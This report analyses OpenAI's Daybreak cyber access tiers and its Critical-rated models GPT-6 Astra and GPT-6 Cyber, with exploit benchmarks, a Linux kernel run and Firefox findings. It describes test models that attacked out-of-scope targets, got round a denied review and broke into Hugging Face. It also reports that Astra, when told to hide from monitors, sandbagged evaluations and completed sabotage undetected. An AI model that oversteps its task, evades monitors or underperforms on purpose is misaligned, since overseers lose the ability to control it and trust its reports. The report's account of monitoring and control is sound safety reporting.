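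Finding more flaws still helps an organisation that can act on them. Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, told Todd that a flaw can be worth fixing before anyone uses it in an attack, though she did not regard a large count as proof of value. A bank with its own engineers can scan its code with Daybreak and install the repair within the week. But a volunteer with 45 reports about her program may be worse off than before. So may a website that runs the program and updates it twice a year, because attackers can learn where to look from each patch she releases.

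OpenAI's case for a head start is therefore strongest for organisations with large security teams and weakest for the small projects that so much other software depends on. An expert who arrives with a tested patch helps those projects more than access to a better model does. When Anthropic announced its wider security programme in October, it said that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

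## Critical-rated models and the Daybreak tiers, September to December 2026

In August, the strongest models that approved defenders could use through Daybreak had a High rating. By November, each tier offered a model that OpenAI rated Critical. The company kept the two tiers and added GPT-6 Astra to Blue. Red later got GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI had trained for security research.

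### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI had warned on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, after more automated tests and expert-led assessments, it confirmed the rating, its first at that level.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A perfect score on public flaws is hard to interpret because a model may have seen the flaws, or even exploits for them, in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer output tokens. During the test it also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. Astra is unlikely to have learned about the zero-days from its training data, so they are better evidence of its skill than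 the perfect score.

The experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an exploit chain that, once someone opened an HTML file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. The V8 chain that OpenAI had advertised for GPT-5.6-Cyber three weeks earlier did not include that last step. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary account *root* access, which is full control of the machine.

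One browser and one operating system are a small sample of the "many" hardened systems in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Irregular found Astra far ahead of Sol on challenges based on real products, but reported that Astra solved none in the hardest group. The higher rating still seems sensible, because Sol's failure to complete any chain like these was OpenAI's main reason for keeping it below Critical in July.

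Stronger outside evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, the weakly defended company network that Sol usually completed, and its designers did not plant a way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run without human help, while Sol never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

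### What ordinary customers got

OpenAI prepared Astra's safeguards to stop criminals from using the model to attack well-defended systems, and to stop the model from causing harm on its own, as OpenAI's test models had done when they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI relied more than before on trained refusals to stop criminals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with about 59% for Sol. OpenAI also let its monitors compare separate conversations for high-risk users.

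To address the second danger, OpenAI trained Astra to respect the limits of its task and added a monitor in case the training failed. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and actions, and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitor covers every use of Astra with tools outside the company and requires "significant compute".

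The training seems to have helped. In a test much like ExploitGym Honeypot, Sol tried to attack the tempting targets around its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Both models were tested without the safeguards that apply to customers' requests. Another test began just after Codex's automatic review had denied an action. A model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer way to continue, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak setting to get round the review. Astra never tried to get round the review.

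OpenAI warned customers that the new checks would create more friction than it ultimately wanted. The checks might wrongly flag legitimate work as cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour and slow, pause or stop it, even if the work had no obvious connection with security. The same could happen to long-running agents.

The consequences depend on how a customer uses the model (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). In ChatGPT or Codex, the system may ask the user to review a flagged action before Astra continues, while through the API, the task stops. Suppose the maintainer of the photo program from the earlier example leaves an agent tidying up her code overnight. She may find a question waiting in the morning if she runs it through Codex, or half-finished work if she has built her own tool on the API. OpenAI did not estimate how often this would happen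 when it announced the limits.

The monitoring also had a weakness. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

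Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) described an "unusual picture" in which the model was better behaved but sometimes harder to monitor. Better behaviour helps most when the user is honest. A dishonest Daybreak member could also tell the model to hide its actions, so OpenAI has less reason to rely on the model's written reasoning alone when monitoring approved accounts.

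As with earlier releases, OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were sufficient.

### Astra's release and its place in Daybreak Blue

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's vetted access, would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would follow "in the coming days". The general version could do defensive tasks, but OpenAI reserved the most advanced security work for approved users.

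For that work, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of alpha testers and then expand access through Blue. Riley reported that on 5 November OpenAI was still extending "early" Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual security researchers. Some defenders with Blue approval must therefore have kept using Sol for at least two months. The independent researcher who found the flaw in the photo program would have been among the last to get Astra, because OpenAI started with organisations.

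Defenders who did get access received a far stronger model than Blue had offered in August. OpenAI's published V8 results for Astra came from a version with Blue access, not the default settings, so they give some idea of what these defenders could do. A browser maker could use Astra through Blue to check whether a newly reported flaw was exploitable, when previously it might have wanted Red for that work.

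From Astra's arrival in Blue until 5 November, the lower tier had the more capable model, because Red's newest was still GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI rated High. Red remained the tier for requests that a general model would refuse, such as an attack on a live system. A defender choosing between the tiers had to decide whether they had more need of a capable model or one that refused fewer requests.

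Vetting for Blue remained at least as important after Astra's release. In August, a dishonest person whom OpenAI mistakenly admitted to Blue would have gained access to Sol with fewer filters. With Astra, that person could gain access to a model able to attack well-defended software, and its trained refusals would be the main remaining obstacle to misuse.

### GPT-6 Cyber in Daybreak Red

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and rated it Critical, like Astra. It was the company's fourth specialised security model of the year. At first, only selected Red customers could use it, through the API and Codex. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), OpenAI limited the release because of concerns that the model could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands. Riley reports that the rest of the tier was to get access over the following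 weeks.

By default, customers' API requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved. Programs identify themselves to the API with a secret key, and a criminal who copies one could otherwise use it from anywhere. The restriction makes a stolen key much less valuable, but it does not stop an intruder who is already inside the customer's network.

The results that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Cyber compare it with three different models:

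| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-6 Cyber | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit a flaw it was given | 48.5% | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 32.1% |
| Remote exploitation | Attack a system over a network | Completed 95% | Astra through Blue: refused every task |
| Linux kernel | Find flaws and build working exploits | 948 exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 |
| Staying within authorised scope | Leave tempting targets alone | 99.93% of runs | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 94.49% |

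If OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has the same 898 tasks as the original, GPT-6 Cyber solved about 436 and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 288. Both scores come from the same announcement, so the comparison doesn't have the problem that made GPT-5.6-Cyber look worse than its predecessor.

The remote-exploitation result shows most clearly what separates the tiers. *Remote exploitation* means breaking into a machine over a network without having an account on it. OpenAI reported that Astra, when accessed through Blue, refused every such task. Lack of ability cannot explain the refusals, because Astra had already built complete exploit chains, and AISI later watched Astra, with its safeguards off, take over a whole network. Improving the settings in Blue will therefore not help a tester who needs this work.

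Red therefore still needed a separate model, even though the general model had become more capable. If anything, OpenAI had widened the difference between the two by training Astra to refuse more. GPT-6 Cyber's 95% matches GPT-5.6-Cyber's completion rate from August, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the two Cyber models are equally likely to comply.

Irregular's tests also suggest that the models differ more in what they refuse than in capability. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular, according to Riley, found the two broadly comparable. GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. This helps penetration testers, whose work often consists of many small steps that have to fit together, but the gain is smaller than the contrast between 95% and a complete refusal implies.

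### The Linux run

The figure of 948 comes from a search of the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described the search the day before the model's release. Linux runs on most of the world's web servers, and its kernel controls what each program on the machine may do.

OpenAI built an automatic pipeline with four stages:

1. Two kinds of AI agent, scouts and analysts, looked for possible flaws in the code.
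2. The pipeline checked whether each suspected flaw was real.
3. It assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.
4. It wrote a patch.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them (about 55%) to gain administrator access. It used at least ten previously unknown techniques. Bot Mutiny reports that Sol exploited 166 with the same research harness (the software that runs the agents), so most of the nearly sixfold difference probably comes from the model.

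All 948 were *local privilege escalation* flaws, which let an attacker who already has some access to a machine gain more control over it. They can't be used on their own to break into a computer from the internet. A criminal who had taken over the photo program, for instance, could use one to become root.

This figure is easier to interpret than the count of 400 or more kernel flaws that OpenAI reported in August, because it includes only flaws that the system had exploited. OpenAI did not name the kernel in August, but if it was also Linux, some flaws may appear in both counts.

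The run cost $1.2 million at API prices, which Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts at roughly $1,280 per flaw. In the spring, Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 came to about $260 per working exploit, but they had given the model the flaw and a way to trigger it. OpenAI's figure includes the search, the failures and the patches. A large company could easily afford a similar run on its own software. A well-funded criminal group with access to a comparable model could also afford one, and could stop once it had found the few flaws it needed.

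Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, which leaves roughly 630 that were not under public discussion. The publicly discussed flaws make the run less impressive as a search for zero-days, but they may have been more urgent to repair because attackers could read about them too.

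OpenAI wrote that the pipeline generated patches for the flaws. The kernel's maintainers still had to accept them, though OpenAI reported that the maintainers were moving quickly. The headline that the model "patched" the flaws is therefore an overstatement.

Patch the Planet had also sped up. By the start of November, OpenAI counted 1,885 findings in 65 projects, and maintainers had accepted 458 patches. That is about one accepted patch for every four findings, up from one for every six in August. But the Linux run alone produced twice as many patches as maintainers had accepted across all 65 projects. Kernel developers have more help than most volunteers, but someone still has to read each change to a program that so much else depends on.

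### The Firefox flaws

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to examine Mozilla's Firefox browser. The model produced evidence and reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. It showed that another 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought.

The Firefox result may be the most convincing of the November results. OpenAI graded the model's work in most of its own tests, but here Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, judged how serious the flaws were. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of serious flaws in its own browser. Mozilla soon began releasing fixes, and Bot Mutiny cites a report that the security notice for Firefox 159 credits OpenAI.

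The reproducible tests matter almost as much as the count. A maintainer can run one to see the browser fail, then run it again after the repair. Mozilla therefore got reports its engineers could check, unlike many of those sent to curl.

Still, an attacker would usually have to combine one of the 81 high-severity flaws with others to take over a computer, because Firefox has its own sandbox. GPT-6 Cyber and Astra had both failed against OpenAI's fully hardened test targets. This was a milder version of the pattern OpenAI had described for Sol in July.

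### A group for critical infrastructure

With the November release, OpenAI created a separate group within Red for people who defend critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It returned to a priority from May, when these defenders were the first to try the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview. Anthropic had made a similar choice a month earlier with its Specialized Access tier.

There are good practical reasons to treat these defenders separately. If a test crashes the photo-sharing website, somebody restarts the server, but if it crashes a water pump's controller, a town may lose its supply. Operators also tend to keep industrial equipment for decades and can rarely switch it off to install a patch, so they may need to know whether a flaw is exploitable before deciding if it justifies an interruption. OpenAI also especially needs to keep attackers from using a model that helps utilities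 test such equipment.

Membership of the group is different from the financial help that OpenAI announced on 3 September, the day it released Astra. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships around the world. It calls its work in the United States Daybreak for America. State and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest.

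The sum is a hundred times the $10 million in API credits that OpenAI offered in February. Much of it is access to OpenAI's own products, which presumably costs the company less than the stated value. The commitment lasts only six months, so a town's water company that comes to depend on Daybreak for security checks will have to pay for it from its own budget in 2027 unless OpenAI extends the offer.

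A small utility may have no staff who can judge a model's findings or supervise an agent, so the training and technical support could help it more than the credits. It could also work through one of OpenAI's partners.

### The tiers after the November changes

Daybreak still had two tiers after the November announcement, but the models in them had changed considerably since August.

| Access | August 2026 | After 5 November 2026 |
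|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | Also GPT-6 Astra, with stronger refusals and a monitor for unauthorised actions |
| Daybreak Blue | Sol with fewer filters | Also early access to Astra, which OpenAI was extending to more organisations and individual researchers |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-5.6-Cyber for every Red customer; GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first |
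| Critical-infrastructure defenders | No separate group | Their own group within Red |

GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had arrived with the new tiers, became the general-purpose model for the Red tier. OpenAI began opening it to all Red customers on the day it released GPT-6 Cyber. Until then, approval for Red had not guaranteed access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI was retiring GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI thus gave its newest model to a few customers and the previous one to the whole tier. This limits how many people can misuse the most capable model, but it also means that most Red customers would start with the model more likely to go outside its assigned task. In OpenAI's test of staying within scope, GPT-5.6-Cyber strayed much more often than GPT-6 Cyber, which did not stray at all once OpenAI added its safety instructions.

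This result should not be compared with the one from the test OpenAI published in September, in which Sol went after the tempting targets 56% of the time. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on Sol, so the tenfold difference between them is probably due in large part to changes in the tasks or the grading. Neither figure is an estimate of how often this happens in a customer's ordinary work.

There is less evidence about misuse by people. OpenAI's September accounts of Astra's safeguards include test results, but no count of Daybreak members whom the company had suspended or caught attacking someone. Without that count, outsiders can judge the vetting only by its rules.

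A Red customer still waiting for GPT-6 Cyber in November had two reasonable choices. Astra, if OpenAI had granted access through Blue, was better for studying difficult code. GPT-5.6-Cyber was the one that would attack a live system when asked, and anyone using it for that had good reason to enforce the limits of the job with network controls.
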